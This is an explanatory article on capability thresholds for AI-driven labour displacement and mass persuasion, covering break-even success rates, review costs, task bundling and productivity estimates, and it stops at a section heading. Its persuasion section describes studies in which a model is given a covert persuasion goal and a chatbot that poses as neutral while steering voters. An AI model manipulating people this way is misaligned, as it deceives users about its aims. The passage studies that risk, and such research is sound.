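# Capability thresholds for AI-driven labour displacement and mass persuasion

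## What a capability threshold is

A capability threshold is a level of AI performance at which a stated effect becomes possible, or at which a rule requires somebody to act. People who work on AI policy apply the idea to many dangers, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. They also apply it to social effects such as labour displacement, in which workers lose their jobs because AI does their work, and mass persuasion, in which AI changes the opinions of large numbers of people by talking to them. The AI in both cases is mostly large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from vast quantities of existing text. These models run chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and "agents" that carry out work over many steps.

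### Causal and regulatory thresholds

In the causal sense, a capability threshold is the level of performance below which an effect cannot happen and above which it can. If correcting a machine's translation takes longer than translating the text from scratch, no agency will cut its translators, however cheap the machine is. Once correcting is quick enough, an agency could cut translators, though it may have reasons not to. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor call such thresholds "necessary but not always sufficient conditions for impact" in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

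In the regulatory sense, a threshold is a level of capability that someone sets in advance. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term for predefined model abilities that call for additional safety measures, and several AI companies have published safety frameworks that follow this pattern. Reaching the threshold creates a duty to act, whether or not any harm has occurred. Whoever sets it is in effect guessing where the causal threshold lies, and can guess too high or too low.

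Capability is one of several measures a rule-maker could use to set a threshold. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of the harm itself. US aviation rules, for instance, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A compute threshold is based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act treats general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations as posing "systemic risk". Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to harm. Risk thresholds address harm directly, but nobody can yet estimate risk reliably for AI. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

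Capability is therefore an imperfect stand-in for harm. The damage a model does also depends on how many people want to misuse it, what means they have and how well society has prepared. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues observed that companies seemed to ask mostly whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and much less how likely it was to do so. The difference matters a lot for jobs and votes, because a handful of people could carry out an attack with a dangerous model, whereas mass unemployment or a swung election needs a very large number of separate decisions by employers or voters.

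AI can also reach a threshold gradually. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, asked experienced workers to rate AI output on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. Success fell by only about 6.6 percentage points for a tenfold increase in task length, and newer models improved on short and long tasks alike. The paper calls this pattern a "rising tide", as opposed to "crashing waves", in which AI would go from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a band of tasks within a short time. Earlier tests on software and research problems had shown a much steeper fall in success as tasks grew longer, so the pattern probably depends on the kind of work. A claim that AI "can do" a task also means little without a stated standard. Across all the models, 60% of answers were minimally sufficient without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's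 and 27% were better.

### From capability to social effect

Narayanan and Kapoor describe a "long causal chain" between gains in AI capability and their effect on society. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the chain into four stages, each with an example: capabilities (the language model), products (a code editor built on one), early adoption (individuals making simple apps) and adaptation (extremely personalised software).

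A causal chain that fits both work and politics runs from capability to use, from use to scale, and from scale to social effect. Use means that someone uses the AI for work or persuasion in real life. Scale means that enough firms do so, or that the AI reaches enough people. The social effect is a change in employment, pay or votes that would not have happened without the AI. Each link has its own obstacles. Lee (2026), in *Position*, lists some obstacles between capability and use at work: cost, missing data, governance rules, managers' beliefs and workers' acceptance. Between scale and social effect, displaced workers may find other work, and rival campaigns may cancel each other out.

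A language model can be capable of a task without being used for it, as drug refills illustrate. In 2023 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated the tasks in US occupations by whether a language model could at least double the speed of the work. Authorising refills and informing pharmacies got the highest rating. In a 2026 report on labour-market impacts, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, agreed with the rating in principle but had not observed Claude doing this task. Legal constraints, special software and the need for human checks can all limit such uses. The gap between capability and use is wide even in occupations that adopted AI quickly. In computer and mathematical work, 94% of tasks were rated as within a language model's scope, but Claude's actual use covered 33%. The 33% excludes rival products, so it understates how much these workers use AI.

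In politics, the chain can fail at the next link, between use and scale. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that a chatbot was about as persuasive as real campaign advertisements once people were in front of it, but that getting them there was harder. An advertisement on Meta's platforms offering a dollar for a conversation with the chatbot reached 8,253 users and produced 73 conversations in which the user wrote at least two messages, fewer than one for every hundred people reached. Recruitment would be a small obstacle for an operator whose chatbot people already use every day, unlike a campaign that has to find its listeners.

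### Tasks, jobs and displacement

A task is one unit of work within a job, such as reading a scan or drafting a contract. A job is a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* gives the example of a plumber, who fixes pipes but also diagnoses problems, estimates costs, orders supplies and explains things to customers.

Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses AI for those tasks. Automation is AI doing a task without a person working alongside it. Displacement is workers losing jobs, hours or openings because AI does the work they did. Public debate often treats exposure as displacement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are highly exposed, but this includes jobs in which AI would make the worker more productive.

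An older wave of automation shows how much exposure and displacement can differ. Forty years ago, accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did the kind of routine work that computers were about to take over. Since then, accounting clerks' wages have risen by 39% and their employment has fallen by 32%, while inventory clerks' wages have fallen by 13% and their employment has grown by 175%. A score that only counted automatable tasks would have missed this difference, which Autor and Thompson attribute to the kind of tasks the software took over. It cut accounting clerks' filing and simple arithmetic but left the difficult reconciliations, so fewer people qualified and those who did earned more. It cut inventory clerks' tracking and pricing calculations, which had required training, and left counting and stocking, which many more people could do.

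Mertens and colleagues designed their rating scale to distinguish between helping a worker and replacing one. Output that scores 4 to 6 out of 9 is useful after a person edits it, which economists call augmentation. Output that scores 7 or more is usable without editing, so the task is a candidate for automation. This distinction applies to tasks and does not translate directly into numbers of jobs. If five drafters with AI can do the work of eight, and clients want no more drafts than before, three jobs may go even though AI only helped the drafters. All eight drafters may keep their jobs if cheaper drafts bring in enough new clients.

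A firm can also displace workers without dismissing anyone, by keeping its staff but no longer hiring juniors. The people it would have hired do not appear in layoff counts, and they may not appear in the unemployment figures either. Anthropic points out that young people entering the labour market often have no previous occupation on record, and that some leave the labour force altogether. It found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed US workers since late 2022, but found tentative signs that fewer people aged 22 to 25 were starting jobs in exposed occupations.

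### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion is changing what people believe, prefer or do by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as the harmful part of persuasion. It contrasts this with "rational persuasion", which has transparent goals, offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the listener's scrutiny. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that researchers still disagree about how to tell the two apart in practice.

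*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) distinguishes manipulation from persuasion by whether the goal is disclosed. Manipulation pursues an undisclosed objective that the user has no reason to suspect, while persuasion argues openly for a position. Suppose a voter asks a chatbot about two candidates, receives five facts that are all true and all favourable to one of them, and switches sides. Checking each sentence of the reply would reveal no deception, and the voter did weigh reasons. Under the paper's definition, the reply is persuasion if the chatbot carries the candidate's name and manipulation if it poses as neutral.

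Concealing which side a source is on is a better mark of manipulation than selecting facts. Canvassers and newspapers choose their facts too, and nobody can state every relevant one, so if selection alone were manipulation, nearly all advocacy would be. A voter who knows which side is speaking can discount what it says and look up the other side's case, but one who expects an even-handed summary has no reason to, and has been misled about the source even if every sentence was accurate. The chatbot that only seems neutral is therefore manipulative.

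A threshold for mass persuasion would count a changed vote whether the method was labelled persuasion or manipulation. A ban on false statements would still allow a model to change votes by other means. Akbulut and colleagues tested something close to this. In one condition, they gave the model a covert goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. They call what they measured "persuasive efficacy" because a change of mind after such a conversation may result partly from fair argument and partly from manipulation. Other assessors combine the two from the start. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines a single risk, a significant shift in opinion through dialogue, and treats "unfair cognitive influence" as a special concern within it.

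### What a "point" of persuasion is

A persuasive effect is the difference in attitude or vote, measured in points, between people who received a message and a control group. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned participants to talk with a chatbot, watch a video of a human advocate or, as a control, watch a video on an unrelated subject. The chatbot argued that undocumented immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fee that US state colleges charge residents. Immediately afterwards, support for the policy was about 13 percentage points higher in the chatbot group than in the control group. Five weeks later the difference was about 5 points, so the effect's persistence, meaning the share of it that remained, was a little under two-fifths.

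"Points" can measure different things in different studies. Akbulut and colleagues asked people to rate their beliefs on a scale from 0 to 100, where someone can move ten points, from 20 to 30, and still vote the same way. Their control group read information cards that already leaned to one side, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to slanted text. The tuition experiment used an unrelated video as its control, so its comparison measures the whole effect of the conversation. Some company assessments have not measured effects at all, but asked raters how persuasive a message seems. Chen and colleagues note that such impressions rarely match the message's effect on people's attitudes.

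### From the test to millions of people

Paid work and political persuasion belong together because both raise the question of when performance in a test becomes an effect on millions of people. In both, the test removes the obstacles that matter most outside it. Mertens and colleagues put all the information a task required into the prompt, but a firm would have to find that information, clean it and get permission to share it. Researchers running a survey experiment pay people to listen, while a campaign has to win their attention. An employer who can save money with AI has a reason to remove these obstacles, but a voter has no particular reason to seek out a campaign's chatbot.

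No single kind of evidence covers the whole chain. Economic and political theory can identify what an effect would depend on, but estimating its size requires data. Exposure scores and tests of AI on set tasks measure capability. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests on models alone cannot measure even the capability to manipulate, because an attempt succeeds only when a person changes their mind. Randomised experiments establish cause and effect for their participants under the conditions of the trial. Lee considers the workplace experiments credible at that local scale but of limited help in understanding how AI spreads or affects a whole labour market. Studies inside workplaces, including those of radiologists who read scans with AI, show what people do with a tool once they have it.

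Employment statistics and election records are the only evidence on the social effect itself, but they also reflect everything else that happened in the same years. Firms adopt AI where they expect it to be most profitable, and a shortage of workers can prompt them to adopt it, so the labour market affects AI adoption as well as the reverse. Small effects can also be hard to distinguish from random variation. Anthropic estimates that its method would detect a rise of about one percentage point in exposed workers' unemployment relative to other workers'.

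The thresholds that companies and regulators have written down are evidence of what they consider dangerous enough to act on. Forecasts record what informed people expect, and their accuracy may differ between the technology and its effects on society. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a description of AI in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor, who disagree with him about most of what comes next, call his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate". They say his predictions about its effects on society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, and Kokotajlo has conceded this.

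## How good AI must be to replace a worker

The break-even success rate is the share of attempts at a task that AI must get right before using it costs an employer less than using a person. This rate depends heavily on what happens to the work AI gets wrong. An AI that fails most of the time can be worth using if someone reviews all its output, but without review it may have to be almost as reliable as the person it replaces.

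### When someone checks the work

Let H be the cost of a person doing the task, A the cost of an AI attempt, V the cost of checking that attempt, and p the AI's success rate. Assume for now that checking catches every failure and that a person then redoes the failed work from scratch. The employer pays A and V every time, and H only when the AI fails, so the expected cost is A + V + (1 − p)H. That is less than H when:

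p > (A + V) / H

If an AI attempt at a task costs $10, checking the result costs $60 and paying a person to do the task costs $420, the AI must succeed about 17% of the time (70/420) to break even. At a 50% success rate, the task costs $280 on average, including paying a person when the AI fails. An AI that never failed would still cost $70 per task, $60 of it for checking.

The employer could also have the AI retry until its work passes the check, as Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*. This takes 1/p attempts and costs (A + V)/p on average, which falls below H at the same success rate as with a single try. Compared with a single try, retrying lowers the cost when the AI usually succeeds or sometimes does (to $140 at a 50% success rate) and raises it when the AI rarely does (from $448 to $700 at 10%). The model assumes that earlier failures don't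 change the chance of success, which is doubtful when the AI has misunderstood the task.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test of AI on professional work, applied the same formula to measured costs. The average task took a professional 404 minutes and cost $361, while reviewing an AI's version took 109 minutes and cost $86. The AI's fee was under a dollar, so the break-even success rate was about 24%. GPT-4o, whose work beat the professional's 12.5% of the time, would have made the tasks slower and more expensive. GPT-5, at 39%, would have cut their cost by about 15%. If review and rework are ignored, GPT-5 appears 474 times cheaper than a professional.

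Both models are well behind those of late 2026, but the work of better models still takes time to review. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that even if GPT-5 had always succeeded, review time would have kept it from making these tasks more than 3.6 times faster.

The formula understates the savings from AI because people often repair a bad draft instead of starting again. In the $420 example, AI would save money even if every draft failed, as long as someone could always repair the draft for less than $350. But the formula also assumes that checking catches every failure, which overstates the savings.

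### What checkers miss

A reviewer who looks for longer finds more errors, but eventually further searching takes more time than it saves. Lijo calculates this for a reviewer who takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten to repair it, when a missed error takes 600 minutes to fix later. In the first minute, the reviewer has roughly a one-in-five chance of finding an error if there is one, and finding it saves 590 minutes. That minute therefore saves time on average only if more than about one draft in 118, or 0.85%, contains an error.

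In this model, improvements in the AI at first save checking time without making the finished work more accurate. The reviewer searches for errors until the chance that one remains is down to 0.85%, whether the AI's error rate is 30% or 3%. The finished work gets more accurate only once the AI's own error rate is below 0.85%. To be 95% confident that an AI has reached that level, the employer would need to check 352 drafts in a row and find no errors.

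This assumes that reviewers know how often the AI errs. Lijo calculates that someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes of checking per task but loses about 33 minutes overall once the missed errors are counted. In a small experiment, an AI reviewer checked briefs containing nine figures from company filings. No wrong figures got through when the prompt gave the true error rate, but one got through in 22.5% of briefs when the prompt understated the rate tenfold.

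Human experts misjudge AI too, sometimes trusting it too little and sometimes too much. *A Better Way to Think About AI* (The Atlantic, 2026) describes doctors using an AI that read medical scans. They often overruled the AI when it was confident, and often deferred to it when it was uncertain and their own judgement was better.

### When nobody checks

Now remove the checker, and let an undetected error cost L. The AI's expected cost becomes A + (1 − p)L. People make mistakes as well, so a person with reliability h costs H + (1 − h)L. The AI is cheaper when:

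p > h − (H − A) / L

The AI can be somewhat less reliable than the person, because it saves money on every task. If a failed task costs $10,000 (L), each percentage point of reliability is worth $100 per task. The AI saves $410 per task, so it breaks even when it is about four points less reliable. If the person gets 98% of tasks right, the AI must get about 94% right.

The threshold for using AI at all is a 17% success rate, and the threshold for replacing an unaided person with unsupervised AI is 94%. But an employer past the first threshold would already be using AI with a checker, and would compare unsupervised AI with that. At a 94% success rate, AI with a checker costs about $95 per task in this example, against $610 for AI alone. Removing the checker saves $60 per task, but each failure then costs $10,000 instead of the $420 it takes to redo the work. Removing the checker therefore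 saves money only when the failure rate is below V/(L − H), or about 0.6%.

| Cost of an undetected error | Success rate at which AI alone beats a person | Success rate at which AI alone beats AI with a checker |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 57% | 90% |
| $10,000 | 94% | 99.4% |
| $100,000 | 97.6% | 99.94% |

An AI with a person checking it is therefore the cheapest arrangement across a wide range of success rates, from 17% to over 99% in the $10,000 case. How many people the checking requires is a separate question.

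### Work with many steps

The calculation so far treats a task as a single step that goes right or wrong. Most work has several steps, and a mistake in one can spoil the rest. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) models production in which a mistake in any of several tasks ruins the product or lowers its value. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

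If every step of a job must succeed and failures are independent, the success rates multiply. Ten steps at 95% each give a 60% chance that the whole job is right, and ten steps at 99% give 90%. If an AI must get the whole job right 94% of the time to work alone, it needs a success rate of about 99.4% on each of the ten steps. A small gain per step can therefore make a useless AI useful, and a good score on single steps is weak evidence that an AI can do the whole job.

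Handing a chain of steps to AI can still save time even when AI usually fails to complete the whole chain, though. Demirer and colleagues consider an employer who lets AI run through several steps and has a person check only the final result. In their example, the first of three steps is slow by hand (25 units of time) and AI does it reliably (95%). The second is quick by hand (6 units) but AI usually fails at it (30%). The third takes 8 units by hand or 4 to check, and AI succeeds 90% of the time. If each step is assigned separately, a person should do the first two and AI the third, which takes 35.4 units in total. If AI does all three, it succeeds only 26% of the time, but each attempt takes 4 units to check, so the expected time is 15.6 units. AI does a step it is bad at because bringing in a person halfway would take more time than the extra failures.

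This depends on two strong assumptions: that checking the final result will reveal a mistake made at any earlier step, and that it takes no longer than checking the last step alone. Running code against a good set of tests comes close to meeting both, but reading a market report may not reveal that it was built on the wrong year's data.

The order of the steps also affects whether AI is worth using. Demirer and colleagues show that, given the same four steps, using AI for some of them can be worthwhile when the two easy ones are adjacent, but not when hard steps separate them. In their model, firms change little as AI improves until the cheapest option is to let AI do a longer run of steps unchecked, and then they hand over several steps at once. Data on how people use Claude fit the basic idea, because AI was more likely to do similar steps in workflows where it also did the neighbouring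 ones. For many occupations, a language model supplied the order of the tasks, since no official source records it.

### Why the last tasks matter most

In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) apply Kremer's idea to a single job. In their model, the value of the output is the qualities of all the tasks multiplied together. A worker relieved of one task can spend more time on the others, which they call the "focus" mechanism.

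Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, works through the model assuming that quality rises in proportion to the time spent. If AI takes over nine of a job's ten equal tasks, the worker can spend the whole day on the tenth and do it ten times as well. Total output then rises as long as AI does each of the nine at more than about 77% of the worker's old quality, because nine factors of 0.77 multiply to roughly a tenth, which the tenfold gain offsets. Few real tasks get ten times better with ten times the attention, so the real threshold is surely higher. The direction of the effect is still plausible, since a lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can think harder about strategy.

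The remaining task also becomes more valuable as the others become more reliable. Suppose nine steps of a ten-step job each succeed 95% of the time. Raising the tenth from 90% to 99% then adds less than 6 percentage points to the chance that the whole job succeeds. If the nine steps each succeed 99.9% of the time, the same improvement adds about 9 points, so an employer has reason to pay more for a person who can make it.

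In May 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, concluded that if AI does 90% of a job, people will spend their time on the other 10% and get far more done. Gans replies in *The Last Ten Per Cent* that this is one possibility, but that lawyers, for example, might instead have less legal work to do, and fewer of them might be needed to do it.

Employers also gain the most from automating a job's last remaining tasks. Imas gives a hypothetical example in which automating one task costs $10 million in software and integration. The firm saves the worker's entire wage if that task is the only one left, but it must keep paying the worker if 19 other tasks still need a person. Employers therefore have the strongest reason to automate jobs that consist of few tasks. Imas compares long-haul truckers, whose work is mostly driving, with management consultants, who research, analyse, present,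 persuade and coordinate. The consultant's job scores higher on measures of exposure, but the trucker's may be at greater risk.

A worker's pay could thus rise for years as AI takes over more of the job and then fall suddenly when it can do the rest, so a rising wage is weak evidence that a job is safe. Gans adds that pay may become hard to predict even before that point, because AI makes the worker more productive but also gives the firm a more credible alternative.

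### Jobs as bundles

O-ring models take a job's list of tasks as given and describe what happens when AI does some of them. But an employer must first be able to separate those tasks from the rest. *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) calls a job a weak bundle if this separation is cheap and a strong bundle if it is costly. AI shrinks a weak-bundle job by taking over some of its tasks, while in a strong bundle it improves the work but the person still provides the whole service.

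Garicano's *The task is not the job*, published in Silicon Continent, gives travel agents and accountants as examples. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's work, and employment of travel agents is more than 60% below its dot-com peak. The agents who remain sell planning and personal service, and their average weekly earnings have risen from 87% of the private-sector average to 99%. A 2013 study gave accountants' occupation a 94% chance of being automated, but the US still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors. Official projections show their number growing and the number of bookkeeping clerks falling.

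A bundle of tasks can be hard to split between AI and people because the employer cannot tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A manager at a Chinese customer-service firm told Garicano's co-author that using AI for routine questions and people for delicate ones would take too much coordination, because a routine call can turn into a delicate one. A bundle can also be hard to split because doing one task makes a person better at the next. Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI writes the code, the programmer may take longer to debug it because they didn't write it, so the saving is less than half a day.

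In *Messy Jobs* (2026), Garicano, Li and Wu argue that how capable AI must be to replace a worker depends on how messy the job is. A summary of a talk on the book, Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), defines an "autonomy threshold" as the level of ability at which AI can complete tasks alone and replace people. Below it, AI helps the worker, as cruise control helps a driver. The threshold is low for clean tasks with easily verified results, and it rises as tasks become bundled and depend on relationships.

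The theory explains past cases well, but predicting new ones is harder. The travel agent's job looks like a weak bundle now that most travel agents have gone. According to the talk's summary, there is little good research on which bundles will survive. Without a way to measure a bundle's strength beforehand, almost any outcome can seem to fit the theory.

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that radiologists are now in higher demand and short supply. The usual explanation is that radiologists do much besides reading scans. Narayanan, quoted on Willison's blog, is not convinced. He knows of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, and suggests that the model of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. He doubts that most people could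 break their own job into tasks that, once all automated, would automate the whole job. If he is right, an AI could pass a test on every listed task and still fall short of what an employer needs.

### Why the threshold differs between occupations

The cost of checking varies widely. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, point out that the first popular uses of generative AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can assess in seconds. If checking costs $5 instead of $60, the break-even rate for supervised use in the earlier example drops from 17% to under 4%. If it costs $400, because the reviewer has to repeat most of the analysis, the rate is 98%. Catalini and colleagues expect cheaper computing to keep lowering the cost of automating work, while human time and experience limit how far the cost of checking can fall. A growing amount of work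 would then be cheap to automate but too expensive to check.

Liability affects both the size of the loss from an error, L, and who pays it. An accountant who signs an audit is legally responsible for it, and an AI cannot be sued. Clients, courts or regulators may also punish a firm more harshly for an AI's mistake than for a person's. If an AI's error costs $50,000 and a person's costs $10,000, the AI must succeed 98.8% of the time to work alone, which is higher than the person's 98%. The threshold falls when others bear part of the loss. A firm that pays only a tenth of a $10,000 error would replace the person once AI reached a 57% success rate, although the threshold would be 94% if everyone's losses were counted.

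The more tasks an AI does, the less its deployment adds to the cost of each one. A firm has to pay a fixed cost to connect the AI to its records, adapt it to the work and train staff. If that cost is $500,000, spreading it over 100,000 tasks adds $5 to each and raises the break-even success rate for supervised use from 17% to 18%. Over 5,000 tasks, it adds $100 to each and the rate rises to 40%. Over 1,000 tasks, it adds $500 to each, which is more than the person costs, so no success rate is high enough to break even.

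Automation that is technically possible can therefore be too expensive at a small scale. In *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?*, Krass reports an MIT estimate that tasks attractive to automate with computer vision account for less than 4% of US labour compensation. The same researchers conclude that partial automation is often cheaper than full automation, because the last and most complex parts of a task cost the most to automate. Outside suppliers can reduce the cost to each firm by selling one system to many. Developers of general-purpose language models already spread much of their development cost this way, though each firm still has to pay to fit the model into its own work.

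### Is risk the real limit?

Gao and Huang (2026), in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*, argue that employers' tolerance for failure limits automation more than AI's capabilities do. They had four language models score 2,087 work activities for technical feasibility and for the consequences of failure, and combined the scores into an index of how far AI could take over each activity. The index cannot exceed 0.3 out of 1 if failure could lead to litigation, and is zero if failure could injure or kill someone. Data scientists rank among the most replaceable workers, at about 0.7, while physical trades and high-stakes care work rank among the least replaceable jobs.

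The index assumes the cap and the veto, so it cannot show that risk is the limit. A comparison with human experts is better evidence. Where the language models disagreed about how risky an activity was, experts in management, law and ethics rated it 0.35 points riskier than the models did on a five-point scale. People who would have to answer for a failure may well set a higher bar than a technical assessment would.

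The cost of rare disasters supports the same conclusion. In GDPval, experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's failures to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. These made up under 2% of all its work. Using the output unchecked would have saved about $360 per task, but catastrophic failures costing around $20,000 each would have cancelled that saving. Patwardhan and colleagues left such costs out of their estimates of savings and did not measure how often professionals make catastrophic mistakes.

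A more capable AI is also less risky, because the expected loss from unsupervised AI is (1 − p)L. Proving that an AI is reliable enough is harder. Where an undetected error costs $100,000, dismissing the checker saves money only if the AI's failure rate is about 0.06% or lower. By Lijo's method, it would take about 5,000 consecutive checks without an error to be confident that an AI had reached that rate. A firm that does a task a few hundred times a year could not complete that many checks before the model was obsolete.

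A more serious objection is that employers who are cautious about unsupervised AI can keep the human check and still cut staff. In the original example, the human work left in each task costs V + (1 − p)H. At a 94% success rate that is about $85, compared with $420 when a person does everything. The same output needs about a fifth of the human labour, even though a person still approves all of it. Demirer and colleagues describe a firm that automates many steps and hires one worker, perhaps a less skilled one, to verify the result.

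One reviewer can check only a limited amount of work. In the example, checking takes $60 of labour per task, so the same output needs at least a seventh of the original work. Reviewers also need experience, which they normally gain by doing the routine work that AI would take over. Catalini and colleagues warn that this could shrink the supply of competent reviewers as demand for them grows, and that competition will push firms to deploy AI unchecked. According to Fortune (2026), some executives are already asking what to do in high-stakes work when keeping a person in the loop is no longer possible.

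The burden may fall mainly on junior staff. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (2026) finds that protecting a bundle of tasks can preserve the senior job while eliminating the less expert job that used to include the automated task. For example, a rule that a qualified lawyer must approve every contract would keep the lawyer employed but give the firm no reason to keep the trainee who used to write the first draft.

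## How automated tasks turn into lost jobs and lower pay

When an employer hands tasks to AI, its prices may fall, its customers may buy more or spend the savings elsewhere, and the workers it lays off look for other jobs. Total employment and pay can rise or fall, depending on the size of these responses.

### The task model

Economists usually analyse automation's effect on jobs and pay with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed into its current form. The model treats the economy as a list of tasks, each done by whichever is cheaper, people or machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which lowers the demand for labour (the displacement effect). It also makes output cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks, which raise the demand for labour if people do them better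 than machines. Autor and Thompson note that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

The displacement effect depends on how much work moves from people to machines, and the productivity effect depends on how much cheaper the machines are. Suppose AI takes over work for which firms paid people $100. If the AI costs $95, workers lose $100 of pay and only $5 becomes available for lower prices or other work. If it costs $10, workers lose the same $100 but the saving is $90. As long as people still have other tasks to do, an AI that barely saves employers money is worse for workers than one that saves them a lot. Acemoglu said in an interview with Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, that even widespread automation adds little to productivity if the machines are only marginally cheaper or better than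 people.

### When lower prices create jobs

Take an industry in which AI halves the labour needed for each unit of output, and suppose the price halves too. Employment then depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is ε, halving the price multiplies sales by 2<sup>ε</sup>, and employment as a share of its old level becomes:

0.5 × 2<sup>ε</sup>

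At an elasticity of 0.5, sales grow by 41% and employment falls by 29%. At 1, sales double and employment stays the same. At 1.5, sales nearly triple and employment rises by 41%.

The price halves only if labour is the industry's only cost and firms pass on the whole saving. If wages make up 60% of costs and the AI costs almost nothing, halving the labour lowers the cost of each unit by 30%. Employment then holds steady only if the elasticity of demand is about 1.9.

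| Elasticity of demand | Employment if the price halves | Employment if the price falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71% | 60% |
| 1 | 100% | 71% |
| 1.5 | 141% | 85% |

If firms keep the saving as profit, the price does not fall and employment halves however elastic demand is. Elasticity can also change as the price drops. A small company that could never afford a lawyer may start sending out its contracts for review, but it will eventually run out of contracts. An industry could therefore add workers at first and shed them later.

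Total employment does not have to fall when an industry shrinks. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers of the first industry spend 29% less on its product, and they can spend the savings on other things that take human work. Economists call the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do the "lump of labour fallacy". But the new jobs help displaced workers only if those workers can do them.

### Bottlenecks

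The whole economy loses out when displaced workers cannot move. A CES production function (short for "constant elasticity of substitution") shows by how much. The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one task makes up for less of another. It is a different quantity from the elasticity of demand. If it is 0.5, and half the tasks are done in amount *a* and the other half in amount *b*, with all tasks equally important, output is:

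Y = 1 / (0.5/*a* + 0.5/*b*)

Suppose *a* and *b* both start at 1, so output is 1. AI then makes the first half of the tasks free, so *a* grows without limit and 0.5/*a* shrinks to zero. If the workers who did those tasks stay idle, *b* is still 1 and output doubles. If they all move to the remaining tasks, *b* becomes 2 and output quadruples.

The effect on pay is just as large. Free tasks earn nobody an income, so all the output goes to the people still working. If the displaced half of the workforce stays idle, the other half share an output of 2, and each earns four times as much as before. If the displaced half moves to the remaining tasks, everyone earns four times as much. The newcomers do not push down pay in this example, but only because the free tasks are available in unlimited amounts.

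Displaced workers may crowd into the few jobs they can easily enter and leave bottleneck jobs short of workers. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) finds that productivity is particularly sensitive to thinly staffed tasks, while wage inequality depends on how many workers concentrate in a narrow set of tasks.

### How large is the productivity gain?

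In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by about 0.55% over ten years. He multiplied together the share of work AI could do, the share of that work where using AI would be profitable, the time it would save, and labour's share of income. He still stood by the estimate in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg.

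Estimates of the time AI saves have changed more than Acemoglu's other inputs. *The AI Productivity Gap* (Adhikari, 2026) compares his inputs with those Anthropic published in January 2026. Both sources put the work AI could affect at just under a fifth of all wages. Acemoglu used an average time saving of 27%, taken from two experiments run in 2022 and 2023. Anthropic's data, from conversations with Claude in late 2025, imply that AI made tasks 9 to 12 times faster, a saving of around 90%.

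Some of this difference comes from Anthropic's method. People tend to give an AI the tasks it does well, and Claude estimated how long each task would have taken without it. Anthropic first estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that allowing for Claude's failures cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points. Bottlenecks would lower it further. Even the reduced figures are more than ten times Acemoglu's, which works out at about 0.06 points a year.

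Adhikari attributes almost the entire gap to the speed-up, but another input also matters. Acemoglu assumed that using AI would be cost-effective for only about one in four of the tasks it could do. Anthropic applied no such discount, reasoning that people would not use Claude for a task unless it were worthwhile. This alone makes a fourfold difference. The aggregate forecast therefore also depends on the same costs of checking and error that determine each employer's break-even rate.

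Acemoglu's estimate is now best treated as a calculation about the AI of 2022 and 2023. His formula is still in use, but different inputs can produce a very different answer. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* illustrates this by comparing his forecast with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula in the same year.

### Expertise that loses its value

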